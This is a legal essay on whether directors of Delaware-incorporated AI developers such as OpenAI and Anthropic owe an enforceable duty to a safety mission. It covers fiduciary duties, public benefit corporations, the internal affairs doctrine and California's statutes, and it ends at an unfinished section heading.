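# Whether directors of AI developers owe an enforceable duty to a safety mission under the law of the state of incorporation

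## The question and the legal background

OpenAI, Anthropic and several other American developers of advanced AI have a stated mission to make the technology safe. Most of them are incorporated in Delaware and operate in California. Corporate law largely determines whether their directors have a legal duty to pursue that mission and whether anyone could enforce it.

Suppose a company is incorporated in Delaware and has its offices in San Francisco. Its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed with the state, commits it to developing AI safely for the benefit of humanity. Its testers report that a new model could help users carry out serious cyberattacks, and they ask for three more months. A competitor is about to release something similar. The board reads the report, discusses it for an afternoon and votes to release the model now. Does any director owe anyone a duty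 to put the mission first?

### Directors, duties and courts

A business becomes a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with any state it chooses, wherever its offices are. The certificate binds the directors and must state the company's purpose. Under section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code, that purpose can be "any lawful act or activity", and most companies write no more than that.

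Stockholders (the Delaware word for shareholders) supply the capital and usually elect the board of directors. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*), the board runs the company or oversees those who do, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. That exception is important for safety missions.

Courts treat directors as fiduciaries, people who must act for someone else's benefit, because directors control other people's money. Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* defines the duty of care as using the care that a reasonably prudent person would think appropriate in the same position. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and in the reasonable belief that their actions serve the corporation and its residual claimants, who get whatever is left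 once the company has paid everyone with a fixed claim. In a solvent company, the residual claimants are the stockholders.

Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1943 that calling someone a fiduciary only begins the analysis. One must still ask to whom the duty runs, what it requires, how the person fell short and what the consequences are. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, took up these questions in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) and distinguished the standard of conduct from the standard of review. The standard of conduct is what directors ought to do, and for whom. The standard of review is the test a court applies when someone sues them for not doing it. This test is usually more lenient, so a director can fall short of the standard of conduct and still win in court.

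The most lenient test is the business judgment rule, which Chancellor William Chandler set out in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and it upholds their decision if any rational business purpose could explain it. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption with evidence that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, did not inform themselves or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that their actions were entirely fair. For takeover defences and sales of the company, courts often use an intermediate test, enhanced scrutiny, under which the directors must show that they acted reasonably. *The Delaware Way*, a page on the state's corporate law website, describes the general attitude as deference to directors who act loyally and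 carefully.

In the San Francisco case, the directors read the safety report, had a commercial reason for the release and took no private benefit. If the company were an ordinary corporation, a judge would very probably let their decision stand, even if the judge thought it was a bad one.

The law also limits who may sue directors. The loss from a bad board decision usually falls on the company, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board controls the company's lawsuits. A stockholder can get around that control with a derivative suit, which is brought against the directors on the corporation's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the corporation. Outsiders generally cannot bring one, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gheewalla* (2007) that creditors may do so once a company is insolvent, because they have by then become residual claimants. The court also held that directors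 never owe fiduciary duties to the creditors themselves, and Laster applied the same principle in *McRitchie* to customers, suppliers and employees. A hospital that loses its records to an attack run with the new model would therefore have no fiduciary claim against the board, though it might have claims under other law.

### The default: long-term value for stockholders

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the directors work for the stockholders' financial benefit. *In re Trados* (2013) concerned a software company whose common stockholders received nothing when it was sold. Laster wrote there that directors must strive "prudently and in good faith to maximize the value of the corporation" for its residual claimants. Because stockholders commit their capital permanently to a company with no fixed end, directors should aim at long-term value, although selling the company immediately may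 sometimes be the best way to get it.

The directors in *eBay v. Newmark* openly rejected that aim. Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, did not charge for most listings. Its controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, held two of its three board seats. They said they feared that after their deaths eBay, a minority stockholder, would buy control and start charging. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which effectively stopped eBay from selling its shares as one block, and defended it as protection for craigslist's public-service culture. Chandler struck the plan down. He admired the wish to serve communities, but the two men had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. He wrote that the "Inc." after the company's name had to mean at least that they would promote its value for its stockholders.

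The holding is narrower than the line suggests. Chandler used enhanced scrutiny because he was reviewing a takeover defence, and he found that its real motive was to punish eBay for competing with craigslist. He wrote that where the business judgment rule applies, courts will not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. He added that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected, nobody could have objected.

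*McRitchie* is closer to the San Francisco case. A stockholder of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleged that its directors had put user engagement, and therefore profit, ahead of safety. He relied on press reports of leaked documents, including internal research that found Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. The board had pointed to $5 billion of safety spending, but the company spent $44 billion buying back its own stock in 2021 alone. He argued that most investors own shares across the whole economy, so directors who damage the economy to enrich one company are harming their own stockholders.

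Laster accepted the factual allegations, as a judge must at that stage, but dismissed the suit. Directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. Directors may consider stockholders' other interests, as diversified investors, employees, customers or members of the public, only as a means to the company's own value.

The default rule leaves directors considerable room for caution. Laster wrote that they can and should consider effects on society when judging what will be profitable in the long run, because a company that makes itself a pariah will not create lasting value. Directors also may not knowingly break the law for profit. A board could therefore hold back a dangerous model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company, or release it on the ground that delay would ruin the company. The rule imposes no duty to choose safety where safety costs the stockholders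 money over the long term.

Directors have less discretion when the company is for sale. In *Revlon* (1986) the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors may consider groups other than stockholders only where stockholders get some rationally related benefit, and that once a board has decided to sell to the highest bidder it must seek the best price. Under that rule, the board of an ordinary corporation running a cash auction could not accept a lower bid because it thought that buyer would be more careful with AI.

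A mission has to displace this default, and the natural place to do that is the certificate of incorporation. In *McRitchie*, Laster described three ways a certificate can do so. It can state a narrow purpose, which exposes acts outside that purpose to challenge as void. It can limit the powers of the company and its directors. Or it can use the exception in section 141(a) to redirect the directors' duties. Meta's certificate did none of these things, so his remarks did not decide the case, and he wrote only that a clause redirecting the duties "would seem to shift" them. His remarks are still the clearest recent judicial account of how such a clause might work.

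Laster also thought the objective could affect whether directors must pay damages. Meta's certificate had an exculpation clause, which frees directors from damages for some breaches of duty. He thought it would not have protected Meta's directors if the plaintiff had been right about whom they served, since directors who deliberately pursue the wrong objective may be acting in bad faith.

### Other legal forms

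A founder who wants something other than the default can also choose a different kind of entity, such as a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company with stockholders, but its certificate names a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Laster used the PBC statute as his model of a permissible way to redirect duties. California law gives the same name to a type of nonprofit, but neither OpenAI Group nor Anthropic is one.

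A Delaware nonprofit is normally a nonstock corporation. It may have members but no stockholders with a claim to its profits. Its directors serve the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. If that purpose is charitable, the main outside enforcer is a state attorney general.

The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), which is not a corporation, govern it through a contract called the operating agreement. Delaware allows them to change or remove the managers' fiduciary duties, and it gives limited partnerships the same freedom. *McRitchie* describes a pipeline partnership whose agreement eliminated every fiduciary duty. When the managing side had its own stake in a transaction, it had only to believe that the deal was in the partnership's best interest. Investors who can give up these protections by contract can also agree to put a mission ahead of their own interests.

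### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has taken most of these forms. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the research. Frazier (2025) recounts in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that they set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit controlled and which capped investors' returns. The business was later held in an LLC, whose operating agreement required the duty to the mission to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

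In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. He was back within days, and all but one of the original directors left. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the reversal to Microsoft, the main investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. It argues that people paid in equity will pull a company toward profit even where its ordinary investors have little power. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) draws a different lesson from the same events, that directors who answer to nobody can hurt both investors and the mission. It notes that some of OpenAI's apparently most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. On either reading, money and staff, not a court, decided the outcome. The mission's priority on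 paper was about as strong as a lawyer could write it, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how much a legal duty can achieve alone.

On 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its for-profit into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at closing as 26% for the Foundation, worth about $130 billion, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The Foundation's control comes from special rights to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them at any time, not from its 26% stake. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except one also joined the Group's board, so the same people owed duties both to a nonprofit and to a company with outside investors.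 Under a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, directors are to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a Delaware public benefit corporation in which a separate trust elects directors. Fried and Reiter write that a supermajority of stockholders can dismiss the trustees. They call this arrangement a "kill switch", while Anthropic calls it a "failsafe".

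### Four premises

For a director in the San Francisco case to owe an enforceable and lasting duty to the mission, four premises must all be true.

1. Delaware law governs the directors' duties, even though the offices, the staff and perhaps most of the people at risk are elsewhere. Delaware Corporate Law's *About Delaware's General Corporation Law* describes the statute as covering only a company's internal affairs, meaning the relationship between its stockholders and its managers. A promise to humanity does not fit easily under that description.

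2. Delaware law contains a duty to the mission. Permission to consider safety is not enough, because directors of ordinary corporations have that already. A statute or a clause in the certificate has to require it.

3. Someone can enforce the duty. That person or office needs the legal right to sue, a reason to bother and a case strong enough to survive the standard of review.

4. The duty outlasts a change of certificate or of state. Companies can amend their certificates, and they can leave. Tripadvisor's directors and controlling stockholder chose to move the company from Delaware to Nevada, and the stockholders who sued, in a case on which Justice Valihura wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court, objected that the move would reduce the insiders' exposure to liability.

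## The internal affairs doctrine: why Delaware law governs directors' duties

The company in San Francisco may have nothing in Delaware except a filed certificate and an address for receiving lawsuits. But if a stockholder sues its directors over the release of the model, almost any American court will judge them by Delaware law because of the internal affairs doctrine. The doctrine is a choice-of-law rule, used to decide which state's law applies when a dispute has ties to more than one.

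### The rule and its exceptions

The US Supreme Court gave the usual definition of the internal affairs doctrine in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). It said that only one state should have authority over a corporation's internal affairs, the matters "peculiar to the relationships" among the corporation and its current directors, officers and shareholders. That state is the one where the company is incorporated. Lawyers call a company incorporated in another state a foreign corporation, so OpenAI Group and Anthropic are foreign corporations in California.

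*Opportunism and Internal Affairs* (2018) notes that the doctrine has no single standard wording and treats the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* as the best example. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. No legislature enacted it, but courts often follow it. Three of its sections matter here.

Section 301 covers acts that an individual could also do, such as signing a contract or injuring someone. A court then uses the same choice-of-law rules as it would for a person, and gives the state of incorporation no special weight. If criminals use the new model to attack a hospital in Oregon and the hospital sues the developer for negligence, the developer's incorporation in Delaware has little bearing on which state's law applies.

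Section 302, which Kersting (2002) quotes in *Corporate Choice of Law*, covers a corporation's other rights and liabilities. In principle, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the events and the parties governs them. In practice, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation "except in the unusual case" where another state has a more significant relationship to the particular issue. The official comments list what falls under this section, including elections of directors, bylaws, share issues, voting methods and mergers. They also say a case might be unusual if the company does nearly all its business and has most of its shareholders in one state, and has little contact with its state of incorporation beyond the filing.

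Section 309 applies the same rule to the liability of directors and officers to the corporation, its shareholders and its creditors. It also has an exception for a state with a more significant relationship to the issue, but without the word "unusual", so on paper the exception is slightly wider for directors' liability than for a company's other internal affairs.

A duty to a safety mission is an internal matter, even though it is meant to protect outsiders. Directors owe the duty because they are directors, under the company's certificate and the statute behind it, and the claim for breach belongs to the company or its stockholders. The same decision to release a model can therefore lead to a stockholder's suit under Delaware law and the hospital's suit under whichever state's law the ordinary choice-of-law rules select.

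Under section 6 of the Restatement, a court first follows any statute of its own state on choice of law, within constitutional limits. It weighs general factors, such as predictability, the parties' justified expectations and the policies of the states involved, only if there is no such statute. California has choice-of-law statutes, so a California court would start with those.

### One law for one board

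The main argument for the doctrine is that a board cannot cast a separate vote for each state. Suppose Delaware law required the San Francisco directors to balance safety against profit, while California law required them to serve stockholders alone. A three-month delay could then satisfy Delaware law and breach California law. Contracts and injuries do not raise this problem, because a company can follow Oregon's rules for a sale in Oregon and Nevada's for a sale in Nevada. According to the Restatement's comments, there is no reason why it should not.

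In *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court also relied on fairness, reasoning that directors should be able to know in advance what law will apply to their actions and stockholders should know the standards to which they can hold directors. The state of incorporation is on public record and rarely changes, whereas the locations of a company's staff, customers and investors change often.

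Critics object that the people who run a company choose the law that restrains them when they choose where to incorporate. Open Casebook points out that other countries often apply their own corporate law to any company with its headquarters, or some other substantial connection, on their territory. American contract law has a similar check, which American corporate law lacks. Courts generally refuse to honour a contract's choice of a state's law if that state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal, unless the parties had another reasonable basis for choosing it.

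The standard defense of the internal affairs doctrine works tolerably well for disputes about money but much less well for a safety mission. It holds that investors know the state of incorporation when they buy and can pay less for shares if that state's law protects them badly. Most of the people at risk from a dangerous model never bought shares and had no price to negotiate. Sterk's *Internal Affairs Revisited* argues that courts should treat the doctrine as a flexible standard. It traces the doctrine's origins as much to history as to policy, and argues that the doctrine matters more now that several prominent companies have moved to states that promise more deference to management. Courts have mostly not adopted this approach. The New York Court of Appeals wrote in 2025 that the law of the place of incorporation applies "with rare exception".

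### Whether the Constitution requires the doctrine

A state legislature can override the internal affairs doctrine unless the federal Constitution requires it. If the doctrine is only a rule that judges developed, California could pass a statute requiring the directors of any AI developer based there to put safety first, whatever Delaware law provided. Whether the Constitution requires the doctrine depends on how one reads a few cases about takeovers and mergers.

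*Edgar v. MITE* concerned an Illinois law on tender offers, which are public offers to buy a company's shares directly from its stockholders. According to Open Casebook's page on *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America*, the law covered any company in which Illinois shareholders held 10% of the class of shares sought, even if it was neither incorporated nor based there. Illinois defended the law partly as a regulation of internal affairs. The Supreme Court answered that a stockholder's sale of shares to an outside bidder is not an internal affair, and that Illinois in any case had no interest in regulating the internal affairs of companies incorporated elsewhere. It struck the law down under the Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden interstate business.

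Five years later, in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Indiana takeover law. Under that law, someone who bought a large block of shares could vote them only if the disinterested stockholders agreed. The crucial difference was that the law covered only Indiana corporations. The Court held that a state has firm authority to define voting rights in the companies it creates. It reasoned that if every state regulates only its own companies, each corporation "will be subject to the law of only one State".

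*VantagePoint* made these remarks a constitutional rule. Examen, a Delaware corporation, agreed to merge with a subsidiary of Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, owned 83% of Examen's preferred stock and none of its common stock. Under Delaware law and Examen's certificate, both kinds of stock voted together, which gave VantagePoint about 1.4 million of 10.3 million votes. If section 2115 of California's Corporations Code applied, each class had to approve the merger separately, so VantagePoint could have blocked it alone.

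Examen sued in Delaware on 3 March 2005, and VantagePoint sued in California five days later. The California judge paused that case to let the Delaware court decide. Examen won, and the merger closed within a week. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, holding that both Delaware's choice-of-law rule and the U.S. Constitution called for Delaware law. The constitutional holding rested on the Commerce Clause and on directors' and stockholders' due process right to know which law governs. The court allowed exceptions only in "the rarest situations", such as a conflict between the law of the state of incorporation and national policy on commerce.

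The constitutional basis is weaker than that confident language suggests. *CTS* upheld a state's power to regulate its own corporations but did not decide how far a state may regulate corporations formed elsewhere. According to *State Takeover Legislation*, two courts inferred from *CTS* that a state cannot regulate the internal affairs of a foreign corporation. One was the Delaware Supreme Court in *McDermott v. Lewis* (1987), on which *VantagePoint* relies heavily. The remark about internal affairs in *Edgar* responded to one of Illinois's justifications for a law that regulated takeover offers rather than internal affairs. *VantagePoint* also cites *Kamen v. Kemper* (1991), but there the US Supreme Court declined to create a uniform federal rule for derivative suits and did not limit what states may do.

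The Restatement's exceptions are also hard to reconcile with a strict constitutional rule, because a court that weighs which state has the more significant relationship is applying ordinary choice-of-law analysis. And Delaware's judges did not need the Constitution to decide *VantagePoint*, because Delaware courts follow Delaware's own choice-of-law rule. The US Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether a state with strong ties to a foreign corporation may regulate its internal affairs. Until it does, the safer view is that the doctrine is a well-settled common-law rule and that the Constitution limits departures from it to an uncertain extent. A California statute rewriting directors' duties at Delaware AI developers would face a serious challenge, but the statute might survive.

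### California's two statutes

California has largely adopted the doctrine by statute. Under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 2116*, the directors of a foreign corporation doing business in California are liable to the corporation, its shareholders and its creditors for any "violation of official duty" according to the laws of the place of incorporation, wherever they committed the violation. California's courts may enforce this liability. Under the statute, Delaware law therefore governs a claim that directors of a Delaware company breached a mission duty.

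Section 2116 refers only to directors. Allen Matkins' *Court Applies Internal Affairs Doctrine Even Though Statute Refers Only To Directors* therefore argues that it codifies only part of the doctrine, although courts often write as if it codified all of it. For officers, such as a chief executive who is not on the board, a California court has to rely on the common-law rule.

Section 2115 pulls the other way. FindLaw's text, current to January 2026, imposes a list of California rules on a foreign corporation "to the exclusion of the law of the jurisdiction in which it is incorporated". The list includes the directors' standard of care, cumulative voting and class votes on mergers. A company is subject to it only if it meets two tests:

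- The average of three percentages, the shares of its property, payroll and sales that are in California, exceeds 50% for the last full year.
- People with California addresses hold more than half of its voting securities, according to the company's own records.

AI developers based in California may still fail the business test, because they sell worldwide and often put their data centres in other states. A developer with 85% of its payroll, 40% of its property and 15% of its sales in California would average about 47% and fall outside the statute. The ownership test is uncertain too. If all of OpenAI Group's stock counted as voting securities, the San Francisco-based Foundation's stake would not be enough alone, and Microsoft's would not count towards the test because Microsoft is in Washington State. Slightly more than half of the stock held by employees and other investors would also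 need to belong to people with California addresses.

The statute also exempts foreign nonprofits, including the OpenAI Foundation, and companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange or the main Nasdaq markets. A developer that goes public on one of them is therefore no longer covered. The law professor Deborah DeMott, quoted in *VantagePoint*, observed that a company might meet the statute's tests one year and fail them the next. For a private developer, a single large data centre in Texas could change which state's standard of care applied to the board.

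It is unclear whether California's courts would enforce section 2115 against a Delaware company. In *Wilson v. Louisiana-Pacific Resources* (1982), a California appeal court applied it to a Utah corporation and rejected several constitutional objections, including those based on the Commerce Clause and due process. In 2003, another California appeal court questioned whether *Wilson* was still good law after *CTS*. The California Supreme Court later described the statute as having survived the constitutional challenges in *Greb v. Diamond Internat. Corp.* (2013), but that case concerned lawsuits against dissolved companies, so the court did not have to decide whether section 2115 was valid.

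Practitioners disagree about whether California's courts will follow *VantagePoint*. A commentator on JD Supra doubts that they will. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Court Acknowledges "Quasi-California Corporation" Decision* (2012), takes the opposite view because the court in *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012) agreed in passing that stockholders' voting rights are internal affairs. That remark is weak evidence because the company in *Lidow* was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so section 2115 could not have applied to it.

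California's legislature, at least, has not accepted Delaware's view. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 2115.5* sets out a later statute that required listed foreign corporations to have women on their boards, regardless of their home state's law. A Los Angeles judge struck the requirement down in 2022 on equal protection grounds, without resolving the choice-of-law question.

Section 2115 would import California's standard of care, which requires directors to act in what they believe to be the best interests of the corporation and its shareholders. The standard does not mention a public benefit. If it displaced Delaware's duties for a public benefit corporation, a safety mission could have less legal support than it does under Delaware law.

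### AI safety as a vital state interest

The California Court of Appeal's *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012) is the best authority for applying California law to more of what happens inside a Delaware company. Alexander Lidow was chief executive of International Rectifier, a semiconductor company incorporated in Delaware and based in California. The company was investigating accounting problems at its Japanese subsidiary. Lidow alleged that its investigators had physically intimidated and lied to employees there, and that the board forced him out in retaliation when he complained. Under Delaware law, a chief executive serves at the board's pleasure and generally cannot sue for wrongful termination. The trial judge applied Delaware law and threw out the claim.

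The California Court of Appeal reversed. It held that hiring and firing a chief executive is normally an internal affair, but that firing one for objecting to illegal or harmful conduct affects public interests that California is entitled to protect. It based this distinction on earlier cases. Courts had applied California law when former directors and officers faced an insider-trading claim under a California securities statute, and when a state official blocked a change to stockholders' voting rights as unfair to California investors. They had applied the law of the place of incorporation when policyholders sued an Illinois insurer over dividends, and when a stockholder of a British Virgin Islands company had not obtained the court approval that the islands' law required for a derivative suit. The Court of Appeal concluded that courts are less likely to apply the doctrine "when vital statewide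 interests are at stake".

One of the interests the *Lidow* court named was protecting citizens from harmful conduct, and AI safety seems to fit. A model that helps people carry out serious cyberattacks could hurt far more Californians than one executive's dismissal. The employees in *Lidow* were in Japan, so the victims need not be local. The San Francisco directors made their decision in California, and it puts Delaware's residents at no more risk than residents of other states. Because the Restatement's exception works issue by issue, a judge could apply California law only to the directors' treatment of safety and leave elections and mergers to Delaware law.

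A California law that could apply here is hard to find. In each case where California law prevailed, the rule came from outside corporate law: a claim for wrongful termination, a ban on insider trading, a permit system for selling securities. A stockholder who complains that directors neglected the mission is relying on a duty that Delaware law created. Displacing Delaware law would remove that duty, unless California law supplied a replacement.

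A judge would also have to overcome section 2116, which requires the law of the place of incorporation for directors' breaches of duty and has no exception for vital interests. Relabelling the claim would not help much. In the dividend case, the policyholders claimed breach of contract, but the court treated the complaint as a challenge to a board decision. A safety exception would also be hard to limit, because the boards of airlines, chemical companies and hospital chains make decisions on which lives depend too, and exempting them all would leave little of the doctrine.

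These objections seem decisive for the mission duty itself. California is more likely to advance its interest in AI safety through separate laws that bind the company directly, or through protection for people inside it who speak up. If the San Francisco board fired its head of safety for warning that the release was illegal or dangerous, *Lidow* would strongly support judging that dismissal under California law. The precedent is limited, though, because the court assumed without deciding that the policies Lidow invoked were enough to support his claim, and he had not yet proved his allegations.

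### Choice of court

Which law applies and which court hears the case are separate questions. A California judge can apply Delaware law, and judges routinely apply the law of other states. The choice of court still affects cost, procedure, how well the judge knows the subject and whether a jury decides the facts.

Companies often use a forum clause in the certificate or bylaws to settle in advance where stockholders may sue. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, in force since August 2025, contains the current section 115. Under it, a company may require stockholders to bring "internal corporate claims", which include claims that a director breached a duty, only in Delaware's courts, but its certificate and bylaws may not bar those claims from Delaware's courts. The 2025 amendment added a rule for other claims that stockholders bring as stockholders,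 or on the company's behalf, about its business or the conduct of its affairs. A company may restrict those claims to chosen courts if stockholders can still bring them in at least one court in Delaware with jurisdiction. According to Plural Policy's synopsis of the bill, the federal court in Delaware counts.

Until recently, it was unclear whether California courts would enforce such clauses. EpicentRx, a Delaware biotechnology company based in California, had a clause requiring stockholders to bring fiduciary claims in the Delaware Court of Chancery. An investor that had put in $5 million sued in San Diego instead, alleging that insiders had diverted other investors' money for their own benefit. Two lower courts refused to enforce the clause because litigants have no right to a jury trial in the Court of Chancery, and California law does not let people waive that right before a dispute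 arises.

In *EpicentRx, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2025), the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts. It reasoned that California's policy protects jury trials in California's courts, not in other states' courts, and that choosing where a dispute is tried is different from waiving a jury in California. The court confirmed that judges should refuse to enforce a forum clause that offends a strong or fundamental California policy, but held that the absence of a jury is not enough by itself. It left the lower courts to consider the investor's potentially important argument that EpicentRx added the clause after the alleged misconduct came to light and that the investor never agreed to it.

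The ruling is consistent with the internal affairs doctrine. California courts have refused to enforce forum clauses that would deprive a consumer, employee or franchisee of unwaivable rights under a California statute. A stockholder suing over a mission duty usually has no such right at stake, because Delaware law governs the claim in both states. The exception would be stockholders of a company that meets the tests in section 2115. They might persuade a California judge to apply California's rules, but after *VantagePoint* they could not expect a Delaware court to do so, so they would have reason to resist the transfer.

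By contrast, in *Masimo Corporation v. Joe E. Kiani* (April 2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a case although it accepted that the fiduciary claims were internal affairs. Masimo, a medical technology company, had sued its founder and former chief executive to cancel an employment agreement that originally promised him $35 million and 2.7 million share units if he left in certain circumstances. The company alleged that the agreement resulted from breaches of fiduciary duty, but the agreement sent all related disputes to a court in Orange County, California.

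Gonen (2026) explains in *Court Of Chancery Enforces Non-Delaware Choice Of Forum In Corporate Governance Contract* that the decision depended on a 2024 amendment, which lets a company make governance contracts with its stockholders and exempts those contracts from section 115. Kiani qualified because he was a controlling stockholder when he made the agreement. California courts will now apply Delaware law to decide whether he and the old board breached their duties. An AI developer could presumably sign a similar contract with a large investor, so a court outside Delaware might one day apply Delaware law to a dispute over a safety mission.

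### One claim in three courts

Suppose the San Francisco company is a Delaware public benefit corporation. A stockholder brings a derivative suit alleging that the directors breached their duty to the mission by releasing the model early. The company's shares are on Nasdaq, and its certificate has no forum clause.

The Delaware Court of Chancery follows Delaware's choice-of-law rule, the internal affairs doctrine. Delaware law governs the claim because it concerns what directors owe their corporation. The company's offices, staff and customers in California do not change this, and after *VantagePoint* that would be true even if the company met the tests in section 2115.

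A judge in a California state court would start with California's statutes, and section 2116 applies Delaware law to a director's breach of duty. Section 2115 does not apply because the company's shares are on Nasdaq. If the company were private, the judge would have to apply that section's two tests and, if the company met them, decide whether *Wilson* or *VantagePoint* was right. The directors' lawyers would cite the dividend case, and the stockholder might cite *Lidow*, probably without success. Delaware law would also determine whether the stockholder must first ask the board to sue, because courts treat that requirement as part of a company's internal affairs. California law would govern ordinary procedure, including whether a jury hears any part of the case. In *Draper v. Gardner* (1993), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit over a Delaware corporation's affairs proceed in California,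 confident that the court there would apply Delaware law.

Because the fiduciary claim arises under state law, a federal court in San Francisco can usually hear it only if the two sides are citizens of different states. The company counts as a citizen of both Delaware and California, so a stockholder from either state would normally have to sue elsewhere. If the stockholder lives in Ohio and none of the directors do, *Erie v. Tompkins* (1938) requires the court to apply state law to the substance of the dispute and federal law to procedure. Under *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), the court decides which state's law to apply by using the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. The judge would therefore follow California's section 2116 and apply Delaware law. If the company were private and met the tests in section 2115, the judge would also have to predict how the California Supreme Court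 would resolve the conflict between *Wilson* and *VantagePoint*.

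## What Delaware requires of directors of a public benefit corporation

Almost any court that hears a stockholder's claim against the San Francisco directors will apply Delaware law. If their company is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires them to weigh the mission against two other interests, but does not require them to put it first.

### Sections 362 to 366

The Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in eight short sections. Ordinary Delaware corporate law applies to these corporations except where those sections change it.

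Under section 362, a PBC must be "intended to produce a public benefit" and to operate responsibly and sustainably. The statement of purpose in its certificate must name at least one specific benefit. A public benefit is a positive effect, or the reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Reducing the chance that an AI model helps criminals attack a hospital would easily fit that definition.

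The section does not state how specific the benefit has to be. The San Francisco company's certificate commits it to developing AI safely for the benefit of humanity. One honest director might think a three-month delay serves that commitment, while another might think a prompt release serves it better because a careful developer has to stay ahead of careless ones. Fisch and Solomon argue for more defined and enforceable purpose statements at listed PBCs, and expect that without them these companies will operate much like ordinary listed companies.

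Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company materially affects, and the named public benefit. The interests of the people affected do not always favour caution. The hospital would gain from a delay, but so many customers may be waiting for the model that a delay would hurt more people than it protected.

Section 365(b) provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The hospital therefore still has no fiduciary claim, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing. Section 365(b) also contains a safe harbor, under which a director satisfies their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary,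 sound judgment would approve".

Section 366 requires the company to send its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards itself. The certificate or bylaws can require the company to publish the statement or use an outside certifier, but the statute requires neither.

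The section sets no penalty for poor results, so the statement helps a safety mission mainly as evidence. If the San Francisco board had reported that it would release no model until its testers had finished, a stockholder could quote that sentence after an early release and ask what had changed.

### No weights and no order of priority

The statute does not rank the three interests or give any of them a minimum weight. Yosifon (2025), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, reads "balance" in a dictionary sense, as weighing things and judging their relative importance, which does not require giving them equal shares. Directors may judge that importance differently from one decision to the next. Like directors of an ordinary corporation, PBC directors choose how to serve the stockholders, but they also choose how much weight to give the stockholders' interests.

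Yosifon therefore warns against expecting PBCs to be cautious, and gives the example of an AI developer formed partly to protect the environment. Its board might decide that AI's eventual benefits to the environment justify calamitous local damage from powering its training. A board with a safety mission could likewise accept a risky release now because the revenue would pay for safety research later.

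Michael Dorff, whose 2024 book on PBCs prompted Yosifon's essay, suggested that every PBC must in a sense at least try to avoid doing unreasonable harm to others. Yosifon sees no reason to expect courts to require reasonableness. The statute's text favours Yosifon, because section 362 mentions operating responsibly but prescribes balancing as the way to do it.

Directors can also keep private how much weight they give each interest. Dorff read the securities filings of several listed PBCs and found that none gave meaningful details of how its board meant to balance its purpose against profit.

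Directors who never considered the mission, or who decided in advance to give it no weight, would still fail the balancing requirement. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. This goes further than the default rule, which lets directors consider safety only as a means to the company's value. Delaware law therefore gives PBC directors a duty to weigh the mission honestly, but they can fulfil it and still choose profit.

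A weak legal duty may still influence behaviour. *A Strong First Step* (2025), an essay from the same symposium, notes that directors who flouted the profit rule would probably face no significant consequences, yet companies often act as if the rule were fully enforceable. It suggests that a different message could change what companies do. This may be too hopeful, because investors and stock-based pay also push directors towards profit, and a safety mission often has no such support.

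### Drakes Landing: the facts

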